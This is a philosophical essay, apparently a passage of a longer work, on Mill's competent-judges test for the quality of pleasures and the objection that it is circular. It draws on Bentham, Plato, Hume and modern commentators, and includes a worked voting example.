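# Mill's competent judges and the circularity objection

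## Mill's test and where it came from

John Stuart Mill (1806–1873) was a British philosopher and, with Jeremy Bentham, one of the two best-known utilitarians. Utilitarians hold that actions are right to the extent that they promote happiness, which Mill defined as pleasure and the absence of pain. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as in amount, and proposed finding out which of two pleasures is better in quality by asking people who know both, whom he called the competent judges. Critics have replied that the test is circular or biased, because Mill can always declare a person who prefers the "lower" pleasure incompetent to judge. Much of this dispute depends on what he required of his judges and what he asked them.

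Mill inherited the problem from Bentham (1748–1832), a friend of his father's who played a large part in his education. Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration. In the procedure described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy*, a utilitarian lists the pleasures and pains that each option would bring to everyone, measures them in this way, adds them up and picks the option with the highest total. The calculation does not take into account what gives the pleasure. Bentham accepted this, writing in *The Rationale of Reward* that the arts have value "exactly in proportion to the pleasure they yield", and that push-pin, a simple children's game, is worth as much as music and poetry, and more if it gives more pleasure. He also had no patience with experts who ranked amusements, and compared "these modest judges of elegance and taste"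 to hosts who spoil their guests' appetite.

Mill later misquoted the remark as "quantity of pleasure being equal, push-pin is as good as poetry", the version people remember. Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the “Quality” of Pleasures*, argues that the contrast between the two men is exaggerated, because Bentham disliked the word "quantity" and used "quality" himself when he analysed rewards and punishments. This correction about vocabulary is fair, but Mill's difficulty remains, because Bentham's actual remark about push-pin is, if anything, blunter than the misquotation.

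Opponents called this a doctrine fit for swine. Mill names none of them, but Crisp (1997), in *Mill on Utilitarianism*, thinks he almost certainly had in mind the essayist Thomas Carlyle, who had mocked utilitarianism as "pig philosophy". Crisp uses a thought experiment to show why the insult had force. A soul waiting to be born may choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who dies at seventy-seven, and the life of an oyster, which feels only a faint, steady, drowsy pleasure but may live as long as the soul likes. Suppose Haydn's pleasures are a thousand times as intense as the oyster's. On Bentham's arithmetic, the oyster's life contains as much pleasure as Haydn's after 77,000 years, and more after that. Anyone who would still choose Haydn's life thinks his pleasures have some advantage besides their amount, and that advantage is what Mill meant by quality.

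A follower of Bentham could still defend Haydn on the grounds that mental pleasures last longer than bodily ones, cost less and do less damage. Mill thought that utilitarians had "fully proved their case" on all these points. But these are side benefits, and Mill wanted to say that some pleasures are better simply as pleasures, so he needed a way to tell which.

### The test, step by step

Mill spreads the conditions for a competent judge over several paragraphs. A judge must have "experience of both" pleasures. In the next paragraph he speaks of people "equally acquainted with, and equally capable of appreciating and enjoying, both", which is a much stricter condition. Someone who once sat through an opera in boredom has experience of opera but does not qualify to judge it. Some pages later he adds "habits of self-consciousness and self-observation", presumably because people who never attend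 to how things feel are poor judges of pleasure, however much they have experienced. He does not require judges to be virtuous, clever or highly educated, so on paper anyone who is keen on both chess and beer can compare them.

Mill's judges say which pleasure they prefer "irrespective of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it", and Mill later sets aside consequences as well. A judge who picks poetry over drink because drunkenness is shameful, or to avoid a headache, is not answering Mill's question. The test must also rule out a preference for variety. In *Recent Critics of Mill’s Qualitative Hedonism*, Saunders takes up Kristin Schaupp's point that people who enjoy both books and cake may refuse to give up books for any amount of cake only because they like variety. A fair test compares some amount of reading alone with some amount of cake alone.

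Mill counts one pleasure as better than another if "all or almost all" of the judges give it "a decided preference". He later relaxes this and lets the majority decide where the judges differ. He gives no rule for a tie and does not report polling any judges.

Mill writes that "there can be no appeal" from this verdict. His argument rests on a comparison with quantity, which Bentham's followers took to be the safe part of the theory. We can find out which of two pains is sharper, or which of two pleasures is more intense, only by asking people who have felt both. Pleasure and pain are different kinds of thing, so we must also rely on the feelings of experienced people to decide whether a certain pleasure is worth a certain pain. A Benthamite who rejects the judges on quality must therefore reject them on quantity too. This is a strong reply to a Benthamite, but it shows only that everyone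 who compares pleasures depends on the judges, not that the judges are reliable.

Mill's test compares two pleasures, but when he reports what the judges prefer, he compares two ways of living. He says people who know both prefer "the manner of existence which employs their higher faculties", by which he means intellect, imagination, feeling and moral sentiment. Few people, he says, would agree to become an animal in return for all an animal's pleasures, and no intelligent person would consent to be a fool, even if persuaded that the fool is better satisfied. Mill attributes this refusal mainly to a "sense of dignity". He denies that it makes anyone less happy, since the fool is merely more content. He writes that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side.

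Mill offers no evidence for this beyond calling it "an unquestionable fact". Saunders thinks he didn't need any, because the critics who called utilitarianism a doctrine for swine already believed that poetry is worth more than push-pin, and Mill only wanted to show them that a utilitarian can believe it too. That seems right about Mill's purpose, but it gives a reader who sides with Bentham no reason to accept the verdict. Saunders also says that Mill's move from comparing pleasures to comparing ways of life is perhaps a mistake. The move makes the judges' job harder, because nobody has been both a human being and a pig, whereas a person can try both chess and beer. Crisp answers that human beings eat, sleep, play and have sex much as pigs do, and so have a better idea of the pig's life than the pig has of theirs.

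Many people who seem to qualify as judges still choose the lower pleasure, and Mill gives two explanations. One is weakness of character. Tempted people take the nearer good while knowing it is the lesser, just as they ruin their health for some indulgence while knowing that health matters more. The other is that people can lose the capacity for higher pleasures. Some begin with a youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and sink with age into "indolence and selfishness", and Mill believes they had already lost this capacity before they devoted themselves to lower pleasures. He calls it "a very tender plant", which dies of mere neglect when a person's work and company give them no chance to use it. He doubts whether anyone who stayed equally open to both kinds of pleasure ever "knowingly and calmly preferred the lower". Critics who accuse Mill of rigging the panel of judges point to both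 explanations.

### Do higher pleasures always win?

Mill states a mild form of the test and, in the next sentence, a strong form. In the mild form, the judges simply prefer one of two pleasures, and that pleasure is "the more desirable". In the strong form, they prefer it even though it brings more discontent, and they "would not resign it for any quantity of the other pleasure" that their nature is capable of. Mill says we may then consider it so superior in quality that quantity hardly counts.

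Crisp takes this to mean that a higher pleasure outweighs any amount of a lower one. Mill can then rank Haydn's life above the oyster's, because one evening of conducting a symphony outweighs any length of drowsy warmth. "Higher" is still relative on this reading. Crisp would take the taste of his favourite cappuccino over any amount of scratching an itch, and reading philosophy over any amount of cappuccino, so the coffee is higher than scratching but lower than philosophy. But he finds the view too extreme as a guide to living. If someone could have either all of Jane Austen, or all of it except *Northanger Abbey* together with a huge and varied supply of lower pleasures, it seems quite rational to give up *Northanger Abbey*.

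Mill may never have held the extreme view that no quantity of a lower pleasure can outweigh a higher one. Schmidt-Petri (2003) argues in *Mill on Quality and Quantity* that the usual reading reverses Mill's conditional. Mill wrote that *if* the judges would not trade pleasure A for any quantity of pleasure B, *then* A is of higher quality. It does not follow that if A is of higher quality, the judges will never trade it. Similarly, a boxer who knocks out his opponent wins the fight, but a boxer can also win on points. Saunders builds on this. He thinks the worth of a pleasure depends on both quality and amount, so a lot of a slightly inferior pleasure can be worth more than a little of a better one. Amount stops mattering only when the gap in quality is vast. He compares this to an academic committee that might prefer a productive philosopher to Edmund Gettier, who is known for a single influential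 paper of 1963, and still prefer Gettier to someone with any number of papers at the level of an average undergraduate's.

Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, replies that Mill introduces the test by saying there is "but one possible answer" to the question of what a difference in quality is. If only one condition can make a pleasure higher in quality, every higher pleasure must meet it, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Beaumont also argues that this condition is the strong one, but he softens it in two ways. First, the judges refuse any quantity of the lower pleasure that *their nature* could take in, which is at most a lifetime's worth, so Mill's sentence by itself does not rank one person's poetry above the bodily pleasures of a million others. Second, he suggests that Mill's rankings apply to the enjoyment of whole ways of life.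 The theory would then allow Socrates to choose dessert over another chapter, as long as he would not trade his life for one with dessert and no books.

The grammar supports Schmidt-Petri's reading, as does a later passage in which Mill speaks of a "rule for measuring it against quantity", since it would be odd to want such a rule if quality always won. Beaumont's argument requires the "one possible answer" to cover the strong sentence as well as the mild one before it, and Mill's paragraph is unclear on that point. The mild form is enough to decide which of two pleasures is better. But the choice between the two forms matters for the circularity objection, because near-unanimity is far harder to get on the strong form. A judge who would give up one novel for a lifetime of good dinners already dissents from the strong form, and Mill would have to outvote that judge or explain the preference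 away.

### Plato, Aristotle and a diary

The idea is much older than Mill. In book IX of the *Republic*, Plato divides the soul into three faculties, each with its own pleasures, and asks which life is the most pleasant. He answers that only the wise have experienced every kind of pleasure, so only their judgment has authority, and they choose the pleasures of the mind. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, compares the two arguments, which match closely. Both Plato and Mill ask which life is more pleasant, not which is nobler. Plato wants judges with experience, insight and reasoning, while Mill wants experience and self-observation. Mill's one real addition is to admit that the fool may be more satisfied with his lot, which is why he has to separate happiness from contentment.

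Aristotle counted a judge's character among his qualifications. In the *Rhetoric* he says that the greater good is the one a better man would choose, and in the *Nicomachean Ethics* he repeatedly treats whatever wise and good people judge pleasant as truly pleasant. He also says that nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much he enjoyed the things children enjoy. This is very close to Mill's line about the fool. Mill knew the *Rhetoric* well because his father had him study it in his twelfth year and arrange its contents in tables.

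Gibbs leaves it open whether Mill borrowed from either of them. In 1865 Mill reread all of Plato in Greek for a review. Gibbs infers from the review's complaints about Plato that Mill did not notice how closely the *Republic* resembled his own recent book.

Mill had the core of the test by 23 March 1854, seven years before he published it. It appears in a diary he kept when he thought he was probably dying, printed in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXVII* (1988). He writes there that "less of a higher kind is preferable to more of a lower", and that the test of quality is the preference of people acquainted with both. Socrates, he says, would rather be Socrates dissatisfied than a satisfied pig. The pig probably would not agree, "but then the pig knows only one side of the question". The first of these remarks puts no limit on how much more of the lower kind might be on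 offer, and Beaumont counts it in favour of the reading on which higher pleasures always outweigh lower ones. The entry does not mention an equal capacity for enjoyment, self-observation, majorities or people who desert the higher pleasures. Mill worked out those points for the published version.

### In what sense the judges are ideal

Plato, Aristotle and Mill each offer what one may call an ideal-judge theory, which settles what is good or right by the verdict of judges with specified qualifications. In Mill's version, anyone with the qualifications has a vote. This definition leaves open whether the verdict makes a pleasure better or only shows that it is better.

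In other respects, Mill's judges are actual people with some experience of both poetry and wine. He does not suppose that they know everything or reason perfectly, and he needs a majority rule because he expects them to disagree sometimes. They compare only pleasures and ways of life, with morality set aside, and do not decide which actions are right.

Later in the same chapter, Mill writes that when a person's own happiness competes with other people's, utilitarianism requires him to be as impartial as "a disinterested and benevolent spectator". This spectator is a more exalted figure than the judges and has a different task. He weighs one person's happiness against another's without favouring anyone, and he needs no particular acquaintance with pleasures such as poetry or push-pin to do so. The judges say which pleasures are better to have, whoever has them. They don't need to be impartial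 between people, so a thoroughly selfish person could still be an excellent judge of opera and beer.

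## Does the verdict make a pleasure better or only show that it is?

Mill's test specifies who should judge between two pleasures, but not whether their verdict makes one better or only shows that it is. The judges might discover that poetry is better than push-pin, as a jeweller discovers that a stone is a diamond. Or poetry might be better only because they prefer it, as a candidate wins only because people vote for her. Mill's early critics addressed this question indirectly, by doubting that anyone who thinks pleasure is the only good can rank pleasures by anything except amount.

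### More pleasure, or something else

Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, raised this difficulty, and so did F. H. Bradley, T. H. Green and G. E. Moore, who all rejected the idea that only pleasure is good. Suppose the judges prefer an hour of poetry to an hour of drinking. If they prefer it because it is more pleasant, then it contains more pleasure, which Bentham could have said, and enough extra drinking would outweigh it. If their reason is that poetry is nobler, or that it develops a person's true self, then something besides pleasure counts, and Mill is no longer a hedonist, since hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself. Moore illustrated the point with colours in *Principia Ethica* (1903). If colour were the only good, red could not be better than blue, because both are equally colours, and anyone who ranked red higher would be using some other standard.

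D. D. Raphael tried in 1955 to show from Mill's own premises that differences in quality between pleasures are differences in quantity. He argued that to prefer something is to desire it more strongly, and that for Mill, to desire something more strongly is to find it more pleasant. Judges who prefer poetry therefore get more pleasure from it. Gibbs answers for Mill that value can come in degrees without being an amount in the way that duration is, but he calls Mill's position intelligible, "even if unconvincing".

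Crisp thinks the dilemma begs the question by assuming that only duration and intensity can make an experience more pleasurable, which Mill denies. On Crisp's account, the nature of an experience also affects how pleasurable it is, and so how valuable. Being mental is no more a separate good from pleasure than lasting four minutes is. If someone asks why it should matter that a pleasure is mental, Mill can reply that it just does. Bentham can say no more than that about intensity, nor can a believer in self-realisation about self-realisation.

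This clears Mill of contradiction, but Crisp himself sees a gap. If nobility can make an enjoyed experience better, it is odd that it adds nothing to an experience nobody enjoys. Mill also needs a different account of pleasantness from Bentham, who treated it as a single feeling that varied only in strength and length, but he never supplies one. David Brink, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Mill, finds a further problem in the wording of the test. The judges prefer the higher pleasure while knowing that it brings more discontent, so it may not be the more pleasant one even for them. Even if it is, we can't infer that it would be more pleasant for somebody who isn't a competent judge.

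Hauskeller (2011), in *No Philosophy for Swine*, also objects to the answer "It just does." He imagines a person who knows nothing about cars, hears that one car is far superior to the rest, and asks what that means. The person learns only that people who know cars prefer it. He might well end up with a good car by finding out what his local dealer drives, but he will assume that the dealer drives it because it is good, and he still won't know what is good about it. Someone could then tell him about the car's speed or safety, but Mill never mentions anything comparable for pleasures. Hauskeller therefore concludes that "quality" is a mere place-holder, and that to call poetry more valuable because of its quality is to call it more valuable because it is more valuable. The Mill scholar Wendy Donner had suggested that quality is an additional property that makes pleasures good. Hauskeller compares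 this to the explanation given by Molière's doctor, that opium makes people sleep by its sleep-making power.

Saunders agrees that the judges must be responding to something, and finds it in Mill's next paragraph, which attributes their preference to a sense of dignity. The judges think poetry is a nobler pleasure than a childish game, and therefore a better one. Saunders also denies that we must be able to turn quality into quantity, since someone can prefer a Toyota to a Hyundai without thinking the Toyota is more of a car.

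Saunders seems right about the cars. "Nobler" fills Hauskeller's blank, but it is the kind of word Mill's Victorian critics would have used against him. Saunders accepts that if hedonism means that only the amount of pleasure counts, Mill gave it up when he mentioned quality. But Saunders thinks Mill can still hold that happiness consists of pleasure, which is a weaker doctrine than Bentham's.

### Green and the sense of dignity

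In his posthumous *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883), Green turned Mill's passage on dignity against him. As Brink presents the argument, the sense of dignity that keeps the judges from sinking to a lower kind of life involves thinking that some ways of living are worthy of them and others beneath them. So the judges prefer a life of thought and feeling because they already consider it valuable, whether or not anyone wants or enjoys it, and they enjoy it because it is valuable. Pleasure is therefore not what makes this life good, which contradicts hedonism. The judges' preference can't make it good either, because they prefer it for a value they think it already has.

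Brink compares this to an argument in Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. Euthyphro defines piety as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. If the gods love the acts because they are pious, then the acts were pious before the gods loved them, and piety cannot consist in being loved by the gods. The same problem arises for Mill's judges. If they have a reason for preferring poetry, that reason is what makes poetry the better pleasure. If they have none, it is hard to see why anyone should care what they prefer.

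Green describes well how the choice looks to the judges, but they could still be wrong about where the value comes from, since people can mistakenly believe that something has value apart from their wanting it. Mill also seems less attached to dignity than Green needs him to be. He says we may give "what explanation we please" of the judges' unwillingness, and he mentions pride and the love of power before he settles on dignity as the "most appropriate appellation". That sounds more like naming a feeling than crediting the judges with an insight. He adds that people in whom this feeling is strong cannot desire anything that conflicts with it, except momentarily. A hedonist could therefore say that an intelligent person who became a fool would have to feel degraded first, and that feeling degraded is unpleasant. But this defence makes dignity one more pleasure or pain to add to the total,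 which was Bentham's view.

### The verdict as a definition

On the constitutive reading, a pleasure is better because the judges prefer it. The best evidence is the sentence that introduces the test, where Mill says he is explaining "what I mean by difference of quality" and "what makes one pleasure more valuable than another". This wording suggests that he is doing more than describing how to find out which pleasures are better. Elijah Millgram took it at face value in a 2000 article on Mill's proof of the principle of utility. According to Saunders, the article holds that the verdict literally makes some pleasures better than others. The article also interpreted Mill as an instrumentalist about practical reasoning, roughly someone who thinks that we can reason only about how to get what we already want. Dale Miller replied in *On Millgram on Mill* (2004) that Mill was not an instrumentalist.

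On this reading, Mill can escape the critics' dilemma by saying that pleasures are the only good things and that the judges' preference explains why some are better than others. But he must then give up what Crisp calls full hedonism, the view that pleasures are good solely because they are pleasant.

It also needs an answer to Socrates. Millgram's later article, *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, which treats the judges' preference as Mill's official definition of a higher pleasure, provides one. Millgram argues that Mill still needed to explain why the judges have the preferences they do, and that he expected psychology to provide the explanation. Mill and his father believed that pleasure spreads along associations between ideas. For example, someone who had a happy childhood in a neighbourhood comes to like the neighbourhood itself, and still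 likes it after moving away. A preference for poetry or liberty would develop in a similar way.

Mill needed to explain the judges' preferences because he wanted liberty to remain a higher pleasure even in the improved society that utilitarians hoped to create. His *System of Logic* (1843) holds that we cannot rely on an observed regularity outside the conditions in which people have observed it unless we know its causes. Association explains the judges' preferences, so they are not arbitrary in the sense of lacking an explanation. But a history of associations is only a cause, and Socrates wanted the gods to have reasons. Association can attach pleasure to almost anything, including push-pin. If the verdict makes pleasures better, then a panel with a different upbringing could have made push-pin better than poetry without being mistaken.

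On this reading, the circularity objection is about definitions. If "better" means "preferred by competent judges", then "competent" cannot mean "able to tell which pleasure is better", because we would need to understand each word before we could understand the other. Mill's stated qualifications mostly avoid this problem. We can describe a person's experience, capacity for enjoyment and habits of self-observation without saying which pleasures are worth having. "Appreciating" is more doubtful, since to appreciate something can mean to see its worth. Crisp would also require a judge to have enjoyed each pleasure "properly and to the right extent". The word "properly" would make the definition circular if the verdict made a pleasure better, but Crisp does not think it does.

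### The verdict as evidence

Crisp, Gibbs, Saunders and Brink all take the evidential reading, on which the judges report a difference that already exists. They rely partly on Mill's own comparison with judgments of intensity. Crisp points out that a pain does not become sharper because sufferers say it is, so by analogy a pleasure does not become better because the judges say so. Mill's wording in the strong form of the test also supports this reading. He writes that the judges' refusal to trade leaves us "justified in ascribing" superior quality to a pleasure, which is the language of evidence. Miller, in *Mill’s Utopian Utilitarianism*, adds a parallel from chapter 4, where Mill says that the sole evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Miller therefore thinks that Mill only appears to be giving a definition when he writes "what I mean".

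Gibbs argues that the constitutive reading is absurd. If the consensus made pleasures better, a judge could find out the quality of his own pleasures only by asking what all the judges had agreed, like a citizen who can't decide how to vote until he knows who has won. This comparison proves less than Gibbs thinks, because voters don't need to know the result to vote, and their votes still determine who wins. Similarly, each judge could say which pleasure he prefers without having any opinion about its quality, and the judges' combined preferences could determine the quality. The comparison with intensity is much better evidence, because Mill makes it himself and it doesn't fit the constitutive reading.

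If the verdict is only evidence, the judges can be wrong, and Crisp thinks Mill allows for this when he lets the majority decide. Crisp says a majority is more likely to be right than a minority. That holds only under certain conditions, which the French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785. Suppose three judges answer independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time. Their majority is then right about 65 per cent of the time, and larger panels do better still. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 35 per cent of the time, and larger panels do worse. Counting votes therefore helps only if we already have some reason to trust the voters, and it helps much less if they all tend to make the same mistake.

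"Better" and "competent" have separate meanings, so the definitions are not circular. The difficulty is finding a reason to trust the judges. We have some outside checks on judgments of intensity. Gibbs suggests that doctors are entitled to an opinion about how bad cancer pain is, even if they have never felt it. It is much harder to think of a check on quality. If the greater value of mental pleasures is a basic fact, as in Crisp's defence of Mill, we can check the judges' verdict only by asking more judges.

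Brink's version of the evidential reading does offer a check. He notices that Mill uses "pleasure" for both a feeling and the activity that gives it, as when he counts music and health among pleasures in chapter 4. On Brink's reading, the higher pleasures are activities, and happiness consists in using the capacities that make us human, above all the capacities to examine ourselves and decide how to live. This view, called perfectionism, fits *On Liberty* (1859), where Mill appeals to the interests of "man as a progressive being". It also gives Hauskeller the explanation he asked for, which is that poetry is better than push-pin because it makes more use of these capacities. Brink admits that his reading makes Mill's definition of happiness as pleasure misleading, but thinks it reconciles more of what Mill says than any other reading.

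It also leaves the judges with little to do. If we know that happiness consists in using our higher capacities, we can rank many activities without asking anyone. If we don't, the judges' sense of dignity is poor evidence for it, because a sceptic will ask why people who take pride in their intellects should be trusted on the value of intellect.

### The verdict as a fact about desire

Zuk (2018), in *Mill's Metaethical Non-cognitivism*, finds important difficulties in both the evidential and the constitutive readings, and proposes a third, which he calls psychological. He interprets Mill as a non-cognitivist, someone who thinks that moral statements cannot be true or false. In the *System of Logic*, Mill separates statements of fact from statements about what ought to be, which recommend something. If calling a pleasure better is a recommendation, there is no fact about its superiority for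 the judges to create or detect. Their preference is a fact about what experienced people want. It would still matter, because Zuk thinks that for Mill a recommendation needs a corresponding desire to justify it. Someone who recommends poetry over push-pin can point out that people who know both want poetry more.

Zuk thinks the psychological reading also makes sense of difficult passages in chapter 4, where Mill notoriously argues that happiness is desirable because people desire it. As a proof that happiness has value, this looks like a mistake, since people desire many things that are bad for them. The argument looks less mistaken if Mill only wants to show that people already want what he recommends.

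How convincing this is depends on whether Mill was a non-cognitivist. Macleod (2013), in *Was Mill a non-cognitivist?*, argued that the usual evidence that he was is weak, and Zuk's article is partly a reply to him. The *System of Logic* contains evidence for both readings. Mill goes on to say that everyone must justify their approval by general premises about "the proper objects of approbation", and it is hard to see how an object could be proper if approval could not be correct or incorrect.

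On the psychological reading, Mill's statement that experienced people prefer the higher pleasures is an ordinary generalisation about human beings, and someone who knows both kinds and calmly prefers the lower is a counterexample. If Mill disqualifies every such judge, the generalisation stays true only because he allows no counterexamples. Even if it holds without these disqualifications, it gives little guidance to a person whose own desires are different. Mill says in the same passage of the *System of Logic* that a speaker's approval is "no sufficient reason why other people should approve", and that presumably applies to the approval of a panel of judges too.

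## Are the judges chosen for their verdict?

On any of these readings, the judges' verdict matters only if they could have reached the opposite one, and critics doubt that they could. Suppose someone who has tried both poetry and push-pin spends all her evenings on push-pin. Mill can say that she is weak-willed or that she has lost the capacity to enjoy poetry. Either way, her preference doesn't count against poetry, and he can say one or the other about anyone who shares her taste.

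Hauskeller makes the charge outright. He asks how we are to recognise a competent judge, and finds only one answer in Mill, which is that people who actually pursue the higher pleasures must still be able to appreciate them. But then we have to know which pleasures are higher before we can pick the judges who will tell us, and he calls this "blatantly circular". In steps, the argument runs:

1. One pleasure is better than another if competent judges prefer it.
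2. Competent judges have kept the capacity for both pleasures and do not choose out of weakness.
3. The only sign that people meet this condition is that they prefer the higher pleasure.
4. So the competent judges will prefer the higher pleasure whatever people in general prefer, and their verdict proves nothing.

Mill accepts the first two steps but never asserts the third. Hauskeller infers it because Mill mentions no other sign of a competent judge, but two passages in *Utilitarianism* count against this inference. In one, Mill doubts that anyone equally open to both kinds of pleasure ever calmly preferred the lower. If preferring the higher were the sign of a competent judge, he would have nothing to doubt. In the other, he lets the majority decide when judges disagree, which would never happen if they were chosen for their verdict. Hauskeller considers the majority rule a further blunder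 because Mill gives no reason why the dissenters should not be the majority. That is a fair complaint about Mill's confidence, but in making it Hauskeller concedes that the judges could vote either way.

Gibbs had raised a milder worry in 1986, that Mill's appeal to experience may amount only to the trivial observation that people who have settled into a way of life don't want to exchange it for another. On this view, the judges aren't chosen for their verdict, but their verdict shows only that they like what they have chosen.

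### Testing for lost capacity

The main reply to the circularity objection is that Mill's claim about the loss of capacity is empirical. He believes that people lose the capacity for higher pleasures before they devote themselves to lower ones, and this could be false. An investigator could follow young poetry readers for twenty years, recording how well they can still enjoy poetry and how they spend their free time. If they give up poetry while still enjoying it as much as ever, Mill is wrong about them. He also says that the capacity dies from lack of time and suitable company, so the investigator could give some lapsed readers both and see whether it revives.

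All this requires measuring capacity without reference to preference. Crisp suggests that someone who enjoys reading Hegel without understanding a word, because it brings back memories of a beautiful lecturer, cannot judge the pleasure of reading Hegel, and neither can someone who prefers Hegel only to staring out of the window of a locked room. A judge needs some understanding and some curiosity. Understanding is fairly easy to test, for instance by asking readers to tell a poem from a copy with one line spoiled. A jaded critic might pass that test and feel nothing, so the investigator would also have to measure enjoyment. People could rate each activity while doing it, on separate days and without comparing the two. The investigator would have to fix the pass mark before learning anyone's preference, and set a comparable one for push-pin.

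Such ratings are not fully independent of preference, because people tend to prefer what they enjoy more. But a pass mark still admits as a judge someone who enjoys poetry a good deal and push-pin even more. Mill's demand for equal capacity is harder to apply. If it means that judges get the same amount of enjoyment from each, then amount gives them no reason to choose, and any remaining preference must be about quality. But Gibbs gives a reason to think this test would produce few verdicts. A keen theatregoer who is also a keen athlete, asked to choose between a play and a run when nothing else favours either one, may have no preference because he likes both very much.

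We need separate signs to identify weakness of will, since weak-willed people keep their capacity for higher pleasures. They often regret what they did, or try to restrict their own choices beforehand. Someone who plans on Monday to play push-pin on Saturday, and is still glad of it on Sunday, shows neither sign, so Mill would have to count her vote. Hauskeller doubts that we can separate preference from choice. He thinks it odd to say that a person who is entirely free to choose, and takes B, really prefers A, though most people who have broken a diet would not find this odd.

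### A worked example

The effect of excluding people depends heavily on the rule used to exclude them. Suppose that 1,000 people have tried both poetry and push-pin, and that 480 prefer poetry and 520 prefer push-pin. Tests then show that 300 of those who prefer push-pin cannot enjoy poetry, and that 300 of those who prefer poetry cannot enjoy push-pin.

| People excluded | Votes for poetry | Votes for push-pin | Poetry's share |
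|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 480 | 520 | 48% |
| Those who cannot enjoy poetry | 480 | 220 | 69% |
| Those who cannot enjoy poetry and those who cannot enjoy push-pin | 180 | 220 | 45% |
| Everyone who prefers push-pin | 480 | 0 | 100% |

Only the exclusion of everyone who prefers push-pin is circular, because it gives poetry every vote whatever the starting numbers, as long as somebody prefers poetry. Excluding only the people who cannot enjoy poetry avoids this, since 220 people who prefer push-pin keep their votes. But that exclusion is one-sided, and it turns a narrow defeat for poetry into a comfortable win, though one well short of "all or almost all".

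Mill requires judges to be capable of both pleasures. This rule excludes people on both sides, and with these numbers poetry loses. But when he explains away contrary votes, he discusses only people who have lost the capacity for higher pleasures, and never mentions the scholar who has forgotten how to play. So the rule is fair, and the critics have better reason to suspect how he applies it.

### Hume's true judges

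The Scottish philosopher David Hume faces the same charge over his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). Hume held that beauty exists only in the mind of the person who feels it, but he thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton. He therefore relied on the joint verdict of "true judges", critics with delicate taste, practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice and strong sense. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, takes the standard statement of the charge from Peter Kivy. In this version, good works are those that good critics approve, good critics are those with the five qualities, and critics with the five qualities are those who approve good works.

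Kivy answered that we can recognise three of the five qualities without knowing which works are good. A critic can show good sense and freedom from prejudice on any subject, and Kivy thought delicacy of taste probably goes with a general emotional sensitivity, which Hume called delicacy of passion. That left practice and comparison. Windsor argues that these need not involve good works either, since a critic should have practised on bad ones too.

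But Windsor thinks Kivy's answer fails for delicacy of taste, the most important of the five. Hume advised people with delicate passions to cultivate their taste, to compensate for the sorrows their sensitivity brings. This would be strange advice if they were likely to have taste already. Feeling strongly about events in one's life is also different from noticing small details in a painting.

Windsor finds a better answer in a story that Hume borrows from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a cask of wine and call it good, except that one notices a hint of iron and the other a hint of leather. The company laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an iron key on a leather thong. In art, rules drawn from works that have pleased people for centuries can confirm a critic's judgement, as the key confirmed the tasters'. A visitor to the National Gallery might notice that a disciple's receding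 hand is too big in Caravaggio's *The Supper at Emmaus*. A companion who accepts the rule about proportion but missed the hand has reason to admit that his taste is less delicate. This is not circular, because the rules come from works that have lasted and not from the critics. Windsor admits that lasting approval is an imperfect guide, since Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth.

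Mill could borrow Kivy's strategy, since looking for a critic's sensitivity outside art is much like measuring capacity apart from preference. The key in Hume's wine-tasting story would help him less. It proved that the two men could taste iron and leather, but everyone had already agreed that the wine was good. Similarly, a reader who spots the spoiled line in a poem proves that she can hear what is in it, but not that poetry is better than push-pin. Lasting approval wouldn't prove that either, because games and drink have also been popular for a very long time.

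### The half-hearted sensualist

A panel chosen without regard to its verdict may still be biased. Gibbs and Crisp both quote Alan Ryan's *J. S. Mill* (1974) on this point. Ryan writes that a philosopher who is only a "half-hearted sensualist" cannot tell how attractive a debauched life is, any more than a sensualist leafing through Hume can tell how enjoyable philosophy is.

Gibbs answers that we can judge a way of life without living it, as long as we know what it consists of and how it has gone for others. Karl Marx could see that factory workers were miserable without becoming one. Socrates ate and drank like everyone else, and he knew the Athenian politician Alcibiades, who lived for such pleasures. Socrates could also compare the times when he was free to philosophise with the times when bodily needs or social duties stopped him. Gibbs thinks someone like Alcibiades can judge the philosopher's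 life too. In Plato's *Symposium*, Alcibiades says that listening to Socrates made him ashamed of his own life.

These examples do not fully answer Ryan's point. Marx was judging misery, and anyone who has been hungry for a day has some idea of what a year of hunger is like. It is less clear that attending a few dinners out of duty shows anyone what debauchery is like for a person who throws himself into it. Gibbs's Socrates compares philosophy that he chose with indulgence that need or politeness forced on him, so his comparison is hardly a fair test of indulgence.

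Crisp grants that some people are too intellectual or too sensual to appreciate the other kind of pleasure, but sees no reason to think that everyone is. He says that many of the philosophers he knows plainly enjoy physical pleasures as well. This is enough to show that qualified judges exist, but not that these philosophers are typical of them. A search that began in taverns might find people who enjoy both kinds of pleasure but rank them differently. Crisp also concedes that Mill's upbringing may have made him a half-hearted sensualist.

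Excluding people on both sides, as in the worked example, would remove Ryan's half-hearted sensualists along with the people who merely leaf through Hume. The remaining panel might be small. Mill says that many people "in all ages, have broken down" in trying to combine the two kinds of pleasure. If so, few people stay equally open to both, and those few may be unusual in other ways.

### Training and class

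Most people can learn push-pin in an afternoon, but learning to enjoy difficult poetry can take years of teaching. Wendy Donner defends education as what qualifies a judge. She has a good case, since a person who can't follow a poem can't judge how enjoyable it is. But teachers pass on their tastes along with their skills. Gibbs cites a passage in Plato's *Laws* that recommends training children until they habitually like what they ought to like. The same dialogue measures the excellence of music by the pleasure it gives to people superior in virtue and education. Judges trained this way would prefer whatever their teachers had chosen for them.

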